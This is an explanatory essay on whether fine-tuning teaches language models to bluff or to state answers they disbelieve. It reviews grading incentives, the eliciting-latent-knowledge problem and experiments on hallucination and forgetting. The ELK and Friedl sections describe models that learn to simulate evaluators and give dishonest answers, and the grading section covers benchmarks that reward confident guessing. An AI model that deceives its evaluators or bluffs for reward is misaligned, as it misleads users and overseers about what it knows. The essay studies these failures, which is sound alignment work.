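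In Schulman's version, as reported by The Decoder, a pretrained model contains a graph of facts, and fine-tuning teaches it a function that works on this graph. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training on the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to look up the fact and state it. If the fact is missing, the same training teaches the model to produce an answer without finding one in the graph. Schulman therefore predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, such as Alpaca, would hallucinate more, because those answers draw on a larger graph than their own. Goldberg adds that such a model may also learn to say "I don't know" when it knows the answer but ChatGPT didn't.

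Later experiments have directly tested these predictions about unknown facts. The same formula gives a different result for a false belief. The model in the Australian example thinks Sydney is the capital with 90% probability. If it imitates a person who always names the true capital, it will say "Sydney" 90% of the time. That answer is confident and wrong, but honest. The imitation argument is a reason to expect a model to state its guesses as facts, but not to expect it to state something it considers false.

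### Grading that never rewards "I don't know"

Tests and rewards can encourage guessing even without a person to imitate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider graders that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". They show that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever the model believes about the correct answer, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right (Observation 1). If a model considers twenty film titles equally likely to be correct, its expected score is 0.05 points for naming any one of them and 0 for saying "I don't know".

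Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used mainly right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got over three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would pick the model that guesses. Giving some credit for abstaining changes the incentive to guess.

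Such a grader, however, rewards the model's best guess. For the model that believes Australia's capital is Sydney, answering "Sydney" has an expected score of 0.90 points, against 0.05 for "Canberra". Right-or-wrong grading encourages a model that doesn't know the answer to bluff, but a model that is confident and wrong has, by its own estimate, nothing to gain from saying anything other than what it believes.

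### When it pays a model to contradict itself

The cross-entropy loss has a similar property. Statisticians use it, among other scoring rules, to get forecasters to report their real probabilities, because honest reports give the lowest expected loss. If the capital really were Sydney with 90% probability, Canberra with 5% and some third city with 5%, a forecaster who reported those numbers would expect a loss of about 0.39. Swapping the numbers for Sydney and Canberra would raise the expected loss to about 2.85.

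But a forecaster commits to an answer before the outcome is known, whereas training changes the model once the label is available. To see whether training teaches the model a habit of contradicting its beliefs, we have to add up the effects of many labels.

If a well-calibrated model is 90% sure of its top answer on each of 100 questions, the label agrees with that answer on 90 questions and contradicts it on 10. For a general change that would raise or lower the top answer's logit on all 100 questions, the gradient is 0.90 − 1 = −0.10 on each of the 90 and +0.90 on each of the other 10, which adds up to −9 + 9 = 0. The labels the model disbelieves push strongly against its beliefs, but the labels it believes are more numerous and cancel that push exactly.

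It is reasonable to assume that a model fresh from pretraining is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that if scaling all of a model's confident answers up or down would reduce the loss, pretraining should already have done so. They cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Suppose instead that the model is overconfident, giving its favourite answers 90% when they are right only 70 times out of 100. The total gradient becomes 70 × (−0.10) + 30 × 0.90 = +20, and training lowers the model's confidence in those answers to about 70%. They are still its best guesses, so training has corrected its overconfidence without teaching it to contradict itself.

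The result would be different if the model could tell which of its favoured answers were wrong. Suppose it answers 100 questions about capitals, each time believing that the capital is the country's largest city, and is right 70 times. Suppose also that it recognises 20 of the questions as being about countries that built a new capital. The largest city is the capital in only 4 of those 20 cases, and the model's second guess is correct in the other 16.

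| What the model says | Correct on the 20 countries with a new capital | Correct on the other 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always its original best guess | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Always its second guess | 16 | at most 14 | at most 30 |
| Its second guess for the 20, its best guess for the rest | 16 | 66 | 82 |

The model gains 12 points by contradicting its original beliefs about the 20 countries, but it would lose at least 40 by contradicting them about every country. If it could not identify these countries, or any other group in which its second guess did better, it could not score above 70.

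However, the pattern that lets a model score higher by contradicting its beliefs is also a reason to change those beliefs. Once the model has learned that the largest city is the capital in only 4 of these 20 countries, it should give that city about a 20% chance the next time it is asked about such a country. Its second guess then becomes its best guess, and a model that says what it now believes also scores 82. In this example, then, training rewards a general habit of asserting disbelieved answers no more than it rewards learning more about capitals.

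Whether a model's errors follow a pattern it can exploit depends on where the errors come from. Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Birthdays follow no rule, so these errors have no pattern to exploit. Capitals come up so often that models rarely get them wrong. A model that believed Sydney was the capital of Australia would more likely have copied a common misconception from its training text. Common misconceptions sound right to people who haven't looked them up, and a model might learn from correct labels to distrust such answers, which would be a gain in knowledge.

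How far a disbelieved label should change a model's belief depends on how reliable the model takes its labels to be, and even a single label can justify changing its best guess. Suppose the model takes its labels to be right 99% of the time and assumes that every wrong label is "Canberra", the assumption least favourable to Canberra. By Bayes' rule, seeing that label should raise its probability for Canberra from 5% to 0.0495 ÷ (0.0495 + 0.0090 + 0.0005), or about 84%. If it took the labels to be right only 90% of the time, the result would be about 32%, and Sydney would still be its best guess.

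Gradient descent doesn't apply Bayes' rule, so fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to revise a belief as a careful reasoner would. There are at least two ways it could instead train a model to assert something it doesn't believe. First, the old belief might be tied to so many others that adding an exception for one question is easier than revising them all. Second, the pattern in the labels might reflect the people who wrote them rather than the world. The model could then do better in training by predicting those people, and training wouldn't push it to change its beliefs.

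### An honest reporter or a simulator of the evaluator

The second possibility motivates the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In the running example of the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a camera films a diamond on a pedestal, and an AI model predicts what will happen in the room. A second component, the reporter, uses the model's internal state to answer questions. The diamond may be safe, or a thief may have taken it and hacked the camera so that the footage still shows it.

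Two very different reporters could come out of training:

- The direct translator reports what the model has represented. Asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, it answers "yes" in the first scenario and "no" in the second.
- The human simulator reports what a person who saw the footage would believe. It answers "yes" both times.

If people can supply correct labels only where the footage is accurate, both reporters agree with every label.

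The Center, a nonprofit research group that works on AI alignment, offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator, and received 197 proposals. Its staff found a way that each main family of proposals could fail. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is identical, even if the situations differ. But a simulator could earn that reward by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a viewer would consider possible.

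Another idea was that developers could penalise abrupt jumps in a reporter's answers. In the example, a robber puts a screen showing fake footage in front of the camera, a little faster at each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two frames, a viewer no longer notices it. The simulator then switches from reporting the theft to reporting that the diamond is safe, although the robber has done almost the same thing as before. But the honest reporter's answers also jump if the model stores its picture of the room as sentences, because a tiny internal change, such as adding "not", can then represent a large change in the world.

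Many of these counterexamples assume that predicting a person is simpler than translating the model's knowledge. This is less clear when the labels are correct but the model disbelieves them. To answer "Canberra", "Ankara" and "Brasília" while believing otherwise, a model has to keep one list of capitals for what it believes and another for what informed people say, whereas a model that has corrected its beliefs needs only one list. But pretraining on text by many different people already teaches a model who tends to say what, so the second list may require little extra learning.

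*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use this ability instead of suppressing it. The method trains the model with evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is. After training, it asks the model to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This would help only if the model's concept of an ideal evaluator extended beyond the evaluators it was trained with.

### What Friedl and colleagues prove

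Friedl and colleagues put the ELK problem into mathematical form. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows how chance events, an agent's decisions and its rewards depend on one another. One diagram, M\*, describes the world as it is. A second, Mᴬ, describes the world as the agent believes it to be. The agent observes some facts o and gives an answer y to a question about a variable Y. Their Definition 5 gives truthfulness its usual meaning, that Y = y. Definition 6 puts honesty in terms of probability:

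- The answer y is honest if and only if, for every other possible answer y′, Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o), where Pr is the agent's own probability under Mᴬ.

By this definition, an honest answer is the agent's best guess, however weak. A model that gives each of twenty film titles a 5% probability can honestly assert any of them, so what Goldberg calls teaching a model to lie would not make it dishonest in this sense. The model would be dishonest if it answered "Canberra" while giving Canberra 5% and Sydney 90%.

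The following three theorems are about "robustly capable" agents, meaning agents that choose the best available policy under every change in the relevant circumstances.

| Theorem | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | What the agent observes is enough to determine the true answer, and the agent is close enough to robustly capable | Its best guess is always true, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones |
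| 5.1 | The evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training | Every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator |
| 5.2 | The evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and training is indifferent between agents that do equally well | Training may produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent |

All three assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 need two further conditions: the agent's answer must not influence the world in any way that affects its reward, and the best policy must depend on how likely different states of the world are. A chatbot whose answers change what its users do next would break the first condition. Even when both conditions hold, the theorems apply only to "almost all"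 such environments.

Theorem 4.1 rests on earlier work by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an agent can do well under every change of circumstances only if it has learned how the world works. The closer an agent's reward is to that of the best possible policy, the closer its probabilities must be to the real ones. If its observations determine the answer, the real probability of the true answer is 1, so once the agent's error falls below one half, it gives that answer more than 50% and makes it its best guess. The model that gives Canberra 5% hasn't reached this point. But the theorem suggests that correct labels a model disbelieves should become rarer as models improve, at least on questions that their training data can settle.

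In Theorem 5.1, a mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict can differ from its best guess about the truth. If 80% of graders hold the popular belief about the Great Wall, a model that knows better earns an average of 0.8 points for saying "yes" and 0.2 for saying "no", so the highest-scoring policy is dishonest. Random slips don't have this effect, because if graders know the truth but press the wrong button 10% of the time, the honest answer still earns an average of 0.9 points and the false one 0.1.

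Theorem 5.2 applies even when every training label is correct. In Friedl and colleagues' example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes. A model could learn to predict whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, and either would fit the data perfectly. The two predictions would differ only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem gives no estimate of how likely a dishonest model is. It also assumes that training does not favor either of two solutions that fit equally well, so it leaves out any such tendency in gradient descent.

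Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 are about evaluators' errors, whether during training or after it. In the Australian example, the label is right and the model is wrong. Theorem 5.1 does not cover that case, because it defines mistakes by what is actually true and concerns agents whose beliefs are already accurate. But to a model that still believes the capital is Sydney, the label "Canberra" would look just like a learnable mistake. After enough training, the model would predict that the grader's answer is Canberra, and it would do best by giving that answer while disbelieving it, for the same reason as in the theorem. If it instead takes the label as evidence about Australia, the conflict disappears. None of the three theorems determines which of these happens.

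Friedl and colleagues come closest to the case of a mistaken model when they discuss how rewarding truth can encourage honesty. An agent that expects a reward for true answers will expect to do best by giving its best guess, even if that guess is wrong. One of their examples is a football referee who wrongly thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their flags and makes bad calls that he sincerely believes. If an infallible video review rewarded him for every correct call, he would still expect to do best by calling what he believed.

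That is true before the first results arrive. Suppose the review then goes against him in all thirty cases where he overruled a linesman. He could conclude that the linesmen are honest, and his calls would then be both correct and sincere. Or he could decide that the reviewers have been bribed too, and follow the linesmen's flags for the reward while believing the calls are wrong. His record would be perfect either way. A sensible referee would prefer the first explanation because the second requires another conspiracy, but fine-tuning may not necessarily lead a model to the more plausible explanation.

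## Experiments with facts the model does not know

Researchers have tested Schulman's warning far more often than cases like Canberra, where the model disbelieves the correct answer. In their experiments, the training answers are either true or about invented people and places, and the model usually has no settled answer that they contradict. The results can show whether fine-tuning teaches a model to confidently state answers it doesn't know, but they are only indirect evidence about whether it teaches a model to say what it disbelieves.

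### What it costs to learn new facts

Gekhman and colleagues ran the founding experiment. They fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 6,142 questions covering 12 relations, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Using their SliCK categories, they varied the share of Unknown questions, whose answers were new to the model, while keeping the training set the same size.

The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. Developers often stop training early, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks. At that point the Unknown examples had done little harm because the model had fitted few of them, but further training made the harm larger. When the training set contained only Unknown examples, accuracy on the test questions was 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% once the model had fitted its training data. Over the same period, accuracy on HighlyKnown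 questions, which the model had answered correctly under every prompt before fine-tuning, fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

A simple formula summarises the results across training sets:

test accuracy ≈ constant + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has fitted, and U is the corresponding share for unknown examples. The formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half the examples are unknown, fitting all the known ones raises accuracy by about 3.7 points, and then fitting all the unknown ones lowers it by about 4.2 points.

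Accuracy also fell on relations that did not appear in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues read this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers without grounding them in what it knew, as Schulman predicted. But they counted errors on facts the model had known, and did not establish whether it had lost those facts or only failed to recall them. A model could learn to bluff about obscure founders without getting worse on famous ones, or the reverse.

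They also tried replacing the Unknown labels with "I don't know". The model then got 61.8% of the questions it still answered right, and this figure did not drop with longer training. This result fits Schulman's explanation and forgetting equally well, because the new labels neither reward bluffing nor contain facts for the model to store. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a more gradual method that weights each training example by how well the model knows the answer. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, and the model expressed uncertainty more often on questions it couldn't answer.

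### What a model says when it doesn't know

To find out whether a model has learned to bluff, one has to ask it questions it can't answer. Katie Kang and colleagues did this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, mainly with Llama 2 7B. They reasoned that a model struggles to learn a separate answer to each unfamiliar training question, but can still reduce its loss by learning one "blind guess" to use for all of them:

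P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

Here sᵢ is the label or reward for example i, L is the loss, and P does not depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar labels. If half of those labels are B and half are C, a model that gives each of them 50% has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A model that spreads its probability evenly over A, B, C and D has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on its blind guess on new questions it couldn't answer.

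They tested this on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and on TriviaQA, which asks for short answers.

| Training | Labels or rewards on unfamiliar training questions | Responses to unfamiliar new questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, supervised | A, B, C and D equally often | Close to an even spread |
| MMLU, supervised | Half B, half C | Close to half B, half C |
| TriviaQA, supervised | The true answer | Mostly wrong answers |
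| TriviaQA, supervised | "I don't know" | Mostly "I don't know" |
| TriviaQA, supervised | "I don't know" on the same number of questions, chosen at random | A mixture that is the same for familiar questions |
| Both, reinforcement learning | +2 if right, −3 if wrong, −3 for abstaining | Guesses |
| Both, reinforcement learning | +2 if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | Abstention |

The model trained on B and C shifted towards answering B or C even when the correct answer was A or D. Kang and colleagues don't say whether they selected questions with those answers or changed the labels, so some of the labels may have been false. The placement of the "I don't know" labels also matters. The model that got them at random saw as many as the model before it in the table, but it did not learn to say "I don't know" to the questions it couldn't answer.

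The reinforcement learning results follow from the average score for guessing. A guess with probability p of being right earns an average of 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, points. That is more than −3 for any p above zero, but more than 0 only if p is above 60%. Both kinds of model started from versions that already abstained on some questions, so training had examples of abstention to reward.

Reward models, which score other models' answers, can acquire the same kind of habit. When Kang and colleagues trained one on data in which all the unfamiliar answers were correct, it gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including wrong ones. For long biographies, they instead trained a reward model on text written by the same base model, which is usually wrong about unfamiliar people. This taught the reward model to give unfamiliar claims low scores. A model trained with it to write biographies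 made far fewer false statements than one trained with a standard reward model, and about as many true ones.

These experiments are the closest test so far of a learned habit of asserting things. The first two TriviaQA models in the table trained on the same questions and differed only in their labels for unfamiliar ones. They then responded differently to questions that neither had seen. The first model's labels were all true, but training on them led it to state made-up answers. A made-up answer need not contradict the model's beliefs, though. If the model has no better guess, the answer is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, even if its confident tone is misleading.

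Kang and colleagues started from a base model, which may already have been inclined to guess. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, started from two chat models that did decline to answer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned both on new facts, either from news after the models' training data ended or from fictional contracts and author profiles. Then they asked 187 questions about things that don't exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport called "ftszeqohwq". Before fine-tuning, both models had acknowledged that they didn't know. After full fine-tuning on either set of facts, neither did so for any question. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, human raters found proper acknowledgements in 0–15% of responses.

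One question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but he died after Llama's training data ended. The original model answered that it had no information about this. After training on the fictional contracts, the fully fine-tuned version answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy", and the LoRA version answered "Ringo Starr's".

Shen and colleagues' method largely prevented this loss. It freezes a random 80% of the weights and penalizes the model for departing from its original responses to versions of the training questions with invented names. The models still learned the new facts, and they acknowledged their ignorance on 95–100% of the 187 questions. For Llama trained on the contracts, that rate was 81% with freezing alone and 63% with the penalty alone.

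The bluffing models may have partly lost the distinction between facts they knew and facts they didn't, instead of keeping it and bluffing anyway. Shen and colleagues plotted the original Llama's final-layer activations, and the facts it knew were clearly separate from fictional ones. After full fine-tuning, the fictional facts it had not seen mixed with the facts it knew. This isn't strong evidence, because a plot of a few dimensions can miss a distinction that survives in others.

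Bluffing can also begin before fine-tuning. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, without question-and-answer labels. The models became overconfident about people they had never seen when they began to learn facts about individuals. Fine-tuning on new people then quickly damaged the facts the models had already stored.

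### Forgetting what it knew

Guy Kaplan and colleagues, including Gekhman, focused on that damage in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, which follows the earlier study's design. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on HighlyKnown facts they had kept out of training. The questions covered four relations, including which country a place is in and what language a work is in.

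In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell about 15 points, to 78%, as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed near 96%, so fine-tuning by itself did not cause the loss. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended 11–12 points lower than when trained without the unknown facts. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model had known less firmly, with a drop of about 21 points for MaybeKnown facts in the smallest model.

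They tried two remedies. One was to train only some of the weights. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately and seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. The other remedy, self-distillation, trains all the weights but penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself:

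1. They fine-tuned the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format.
2. They froze a copy of this model, called the teacher.
3. They continued training on the known and unknown facts together, with the loss −ln q(label) + λ Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)), where p is the teacher's probability for each answer y and q is that of the model in training.

The second term is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. The default settings gave both terms equal weight (λ = 1) and sharpened the probabilities in the second term.

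| What they trained | Unknown training facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, known facts only | (none in training) | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers preserved the model's knowledge of the old facts because it learned almost none of the new ones. It still learned the question format, so the method suits a developer who wants to change a model's style but not its knowledge. According to an appendix in the paper, however, training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, and only a single weight matrix within it should be trained. This conflicts with the 93.1% in the table.

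Self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2 while the model learned nearly as many new facts. Keeping the weights close to their earlier values didn't work nearly as well. The probabilities of the likely answers were what mattered. In a related test, applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

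Both remedies also helped with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses that contains facts only incidentally. Training on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered held-out factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the two remedies differed by about two questions.

### Three explanations for the forgetting

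Kaplan and colleagues compared three possible causes:

- Imitated behaviour: every training example rewards giving an answer, so the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows. In that case, unknown facts should do the same damage whatever they are about.
- Limited capacity: the model has only so much room, and new facts push out old ones. The damage should then be widespread and should grow with the number of new facts.
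- Interference: learning a new fact disturbs the stored facts whose subjects the model represents in a similar way. Only facts about similar subjects should suffer.

To separate them, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names that combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers trained the model on between a thousand and a million of these facts, then tested it on real places it had known beforehand.

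The model learned all the invented facts in every condition. After it learned a million facts about places with plausible names, its accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points. When codes replaced the place names, accuracy dropped by at most 4 points, however many facts the model learned. If the model had learned to answer without knowing, the codes should have done as much harm as the names. If it had run out of capacity, a million facts about codes should have had the same effect. Replacing the countries in the answers with invented names or codes made little difference, so the damage depended on the subject of the fact and very little on the answer.

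Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place name with pieces of code. With 10,000 facts of each kind, forgetting was greater when the original model's representations of the invented places were more similar to those of real cities.

| Invented places | Average similarity to real cities (cosine) | Drop in accuracy on real places |
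|---|---|---|
| Codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their mathematical account treats the model as a memory that links a vector k for each subject to a vector u for each answer. A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of answer y for Milan by

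Δs(y, Milan) = η · ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

where η is the size of the step, ū is the average answer vector weighted by the model's current probabilities for Bergadena, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. If it is large, the step also pushes Milan towards Greece, and after enough such steps Greece may overtake Italy. The account predicts which facts will suffer most, but not by how much. A similarity of 0.45 is well above zero, yet the codes did almost no harm.

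Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*) propose a different mechanism. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about others who had not appeared in its training. Afterwards the model attended less to the person's name in a question and relied more on the surrounding words. The less it attended to the name, the more errors it made about the people it had already learned about. A penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to its earlier values reduced these errors.

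The errors also spread more to tasks with similar wording. When the researchers trained a model on a reasoning task about people it did not know, accuracy on that task fell by about 26%. Accuracy fell by 17–19% on related tasks with similar wording, even if they asked something different, and by 6–7% on tasks with different wording, even if they asked the same thing. This could explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw harm on relations outside the training set, since short factual questions tend to be worded alike.

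The two mechanisms may operate together, but changes to the attention weights can't be essential. Kaplan and colleagues found the same forgetting when they trained only the feed-forward layers. (Attention can still shift in that case, because the layers feed into one another.)

Dang and colleagues also have better evidence on whether the old facts are erased. They trained a model only on people it didn't know and then, at the very end, on some it did. When the known people made up 20% of the data, accuracy on other known people came close to that of a model trained only on known ones. Mixing the same examples in throughout training worked less well. Accuracy recovered even for kinds of facts that the late examples didn't cover, such as people's universities. Those examples could hardly have restored erased facts of a kind they didn't cover, so much of the loss was probably a failure to recall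 facts the model still had.

### Forgetting and bluffing are different errors

Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, whereas Kang and colleagues measured what a model says when it doesn't know the answer. The test with codes is good evidence that imitated behaviour doesn't explain most of the forgetting, but it does not refute the finding that models learn from their training labels how to respond to unfamiliar questions.

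The blind-guess hypothesis predicts that known facts should be fairly safe, because the model guesses only when a question is unfamiliar. A model trained on a million codes might still place Milan in Italy while confidently naming a country for any code or village it had never come across. Kaplan and colleagues did not ask it about such places. A further experiment could connect the two lines of work by asking the models trained on names and on codes about places they never knew, and measuring how often each declines to answer. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that neither would decline very often without some safeguard, since training on fictional contracts was enough to make chat models answer questions about imaginary sports.

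### Disbelieved labels among the unknown ones

The models in these experiments probably disbelieved some of the "unknown" answers. SliCK's Unknown category can include facts on which the model is consistently wrong. In Kang and colleagues' multiple-choice test, a question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct answer less than about 70% probability (a loss above 0.36). A model with no idea of the answer would give each of the four options 25%, for a loss of 1.39, so any higher loss means that the model preferred a wrong option. The model that gives Canberra 5% has a loss of 3.0, so the question about Australia's capital would count as extremely unfamiliar by this measure.

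The model trained on B and C may therefore sometimes have switched from the option it favoured to one it considered less likely. That would be a small case of asserting a disbelieved answer, but the published averages combine these questions with ones where the model had no preference.

Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, which the model tends to get wrong. Before fine-tuning, the model got about 15–17% of them right in the test format. Training only on HighlyKnown facts cut this to 4–5%, while training that included unknown facts left it at about 14%. Training only on HighlyKnown facts thus protected what the model knew well but made it less likely to give correct answers that it already ranked below a wrong one.

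Self-distillation would probably also treat the two kinds of label differently. With equal weights and no sharpening, its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and the label's. For a film with twenty equally likely titles, the correct one would get 52.5% and each of the others 2.5%. For Australia's capital, Canberra would also get 52.5%, but Sydney would keep 45%. The model would usually answer correctly in both cases, but in the second its old answer would still be nearly as likely as the correct one.

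The interference formula suggests another difference. Training on a disbelieved label mostly lowers the probability of the one answer the model would have given, and according to the formula, this effect carries over to questions with similar subjects. Training on "Canberra" as Australia's capital could therefore also make the model less likely to answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's largest city, where Sydney is correct.

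## Experiments on whether a contradicted belief changes with the answer

A model that is confident of a wrong answer may still give it after fine-tuning. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and OLMo models until the loss levelled off, then tested them on their training examples. Across ten datasets, the models failed to learn an average of 15.3% of the examples.

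Xue and colleagues turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the training answer and plausible wrong answers as the options, and asked the model five times. An example counted as unlearned if the model picked the training answer less than 20% of the time, which here means never. If the training answer was free text, the model needed to do more than repeat it to pass. For example, a model that says "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital but picks Sydney from a list all five times would fail.

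### Confident mistakes

Xue and colleagues give five causes of incomplete learning, and one is a conflict between the label and what the model learned in pretraining. They look for conflicts before fine-tuning with a simple rule:

conflict = 1 if P(y | x) > T and y ≠ label, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the question, y is the model's answer and T is a confidence threshold. A model that assigns 90% probability to Sydney meets the condition for any T below 0.9. A model that assigns 5% to each of twenty film titles meets it only if T is below 0.05. The rule therefore separates disbelieved labels from unknown facts, which neither the loss nor the SliCK categories can do.

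According to Xue and colleagues, these high-confidence errors are hard to correct and make fine-tuning slow or unstable. Before fine-tuning, they therefore continue pretraining the model on general text mixed with reference texts about the subject of each conflict. They tested this with four models on four sets of science, commonsense, social and medical questions. Conflicts fell from 9–15% of the questions to 7–11%, and accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

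The labels in this experiment were correct, so it bears directly on the Canberra case. The effect was modest, with roughly three quarters of the conflicts remaining in every combination of model and dataset. The evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can't resolve these conflicts is also limited. Xue and colleagues showed that more fine-tuning helps little with some examples. Going from two passes through the data to ten raised the share of medical examples learned from 65.3% to 66.8%, while continued pretraining raised it to 82.1%. But that test covered knowledge the models lacked rather than mistakes they were confident about.

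### Turning down the contradictions

Another approach leaves the model's belief alone and weakens the training signal that contradicts it. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated why supervised fine-tuning damages a model's general abilities more than on-policy reinforcement learning does. They compared the text used in each and found that only the fine-tuning data contained many "confident conflicts", which are tokens (pieces of text) to which the model gives a low probability while giving a different token a very high one.

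The second half of that definition depends on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ P(v) ln P(v), summed over every possible next token v

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In a first experiment, Diao and colleagues ignored the loss on tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, and most of the damage to general abilities disappeared. They then replaced the cut-off with a gradual weight:

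L = −Σ (Hₜ / ln 20) · ln P(yₜ | everything before it)

The sum runs over the tokens yₜ of the training answer, and Hₜ is the entropy over the model's 20 most likely tokens at that point. Dividing Hₜ by ln 20, or about 3.0, keeps the weight between 0 and 1.

For a model that gives Sydney 90%, Canberra 5% and one other city 5%, the entropy is 0.39 and the weight is 0.13, so the loss on "Canberra" falls from 3.0 to about 0.4. For the model that gives twenty film titles equal probability, the weight is 1 and the loss stays at 3.0. The method therefore trains more strongly on unknown facts than on disbelieved labels. Wu and colleagues' method of multiplying the loss by the label's probability gives both examples a weight of 0.05, so it can't distinguish them.

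The table shows changes from the original model, in points. The general score averages tests of exam knowledge, instruction following and Chinese comprehension.

| Model and subject | Ordinary fine-tuning: subject score | Ordinary fine-tuning: general score | Entropy-adaptive: subject score | Entropy-adaptive: general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths | +1.1 | −4.6 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, maths | +22.7 | −3.2 | +21.7 | −1.1 |
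| GLM4-9B, maths | +5.6 | −6.0 | +4.9 | −3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | +1.0 | −4.8 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, use of software tools | +0.9 | −6.3 | +0.3 | −3.6 |

Diao and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the size of the gradient, which they describe as very large when a confident model is trained on a label that contradicts its belief. But when the model gives each label a 5% probability, the gradient on the logits is only moderately larger for the Canberra example than for the film example, with a length of about 1.3 compared with 1.0. It may matter more that the Canberra gradient pushes down mostly one answer.

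A confident conflict can also be a difference in wording rather than a fact the model disbelieves. In Diao and colleagues' illustration, the model expects "ball" and the label is "truncated icosahedron", which describes the same object. The maths answers came from a larger model, and Diao and colleagues kept only the correct ones, but many of the conflicts in them must still be about wording.

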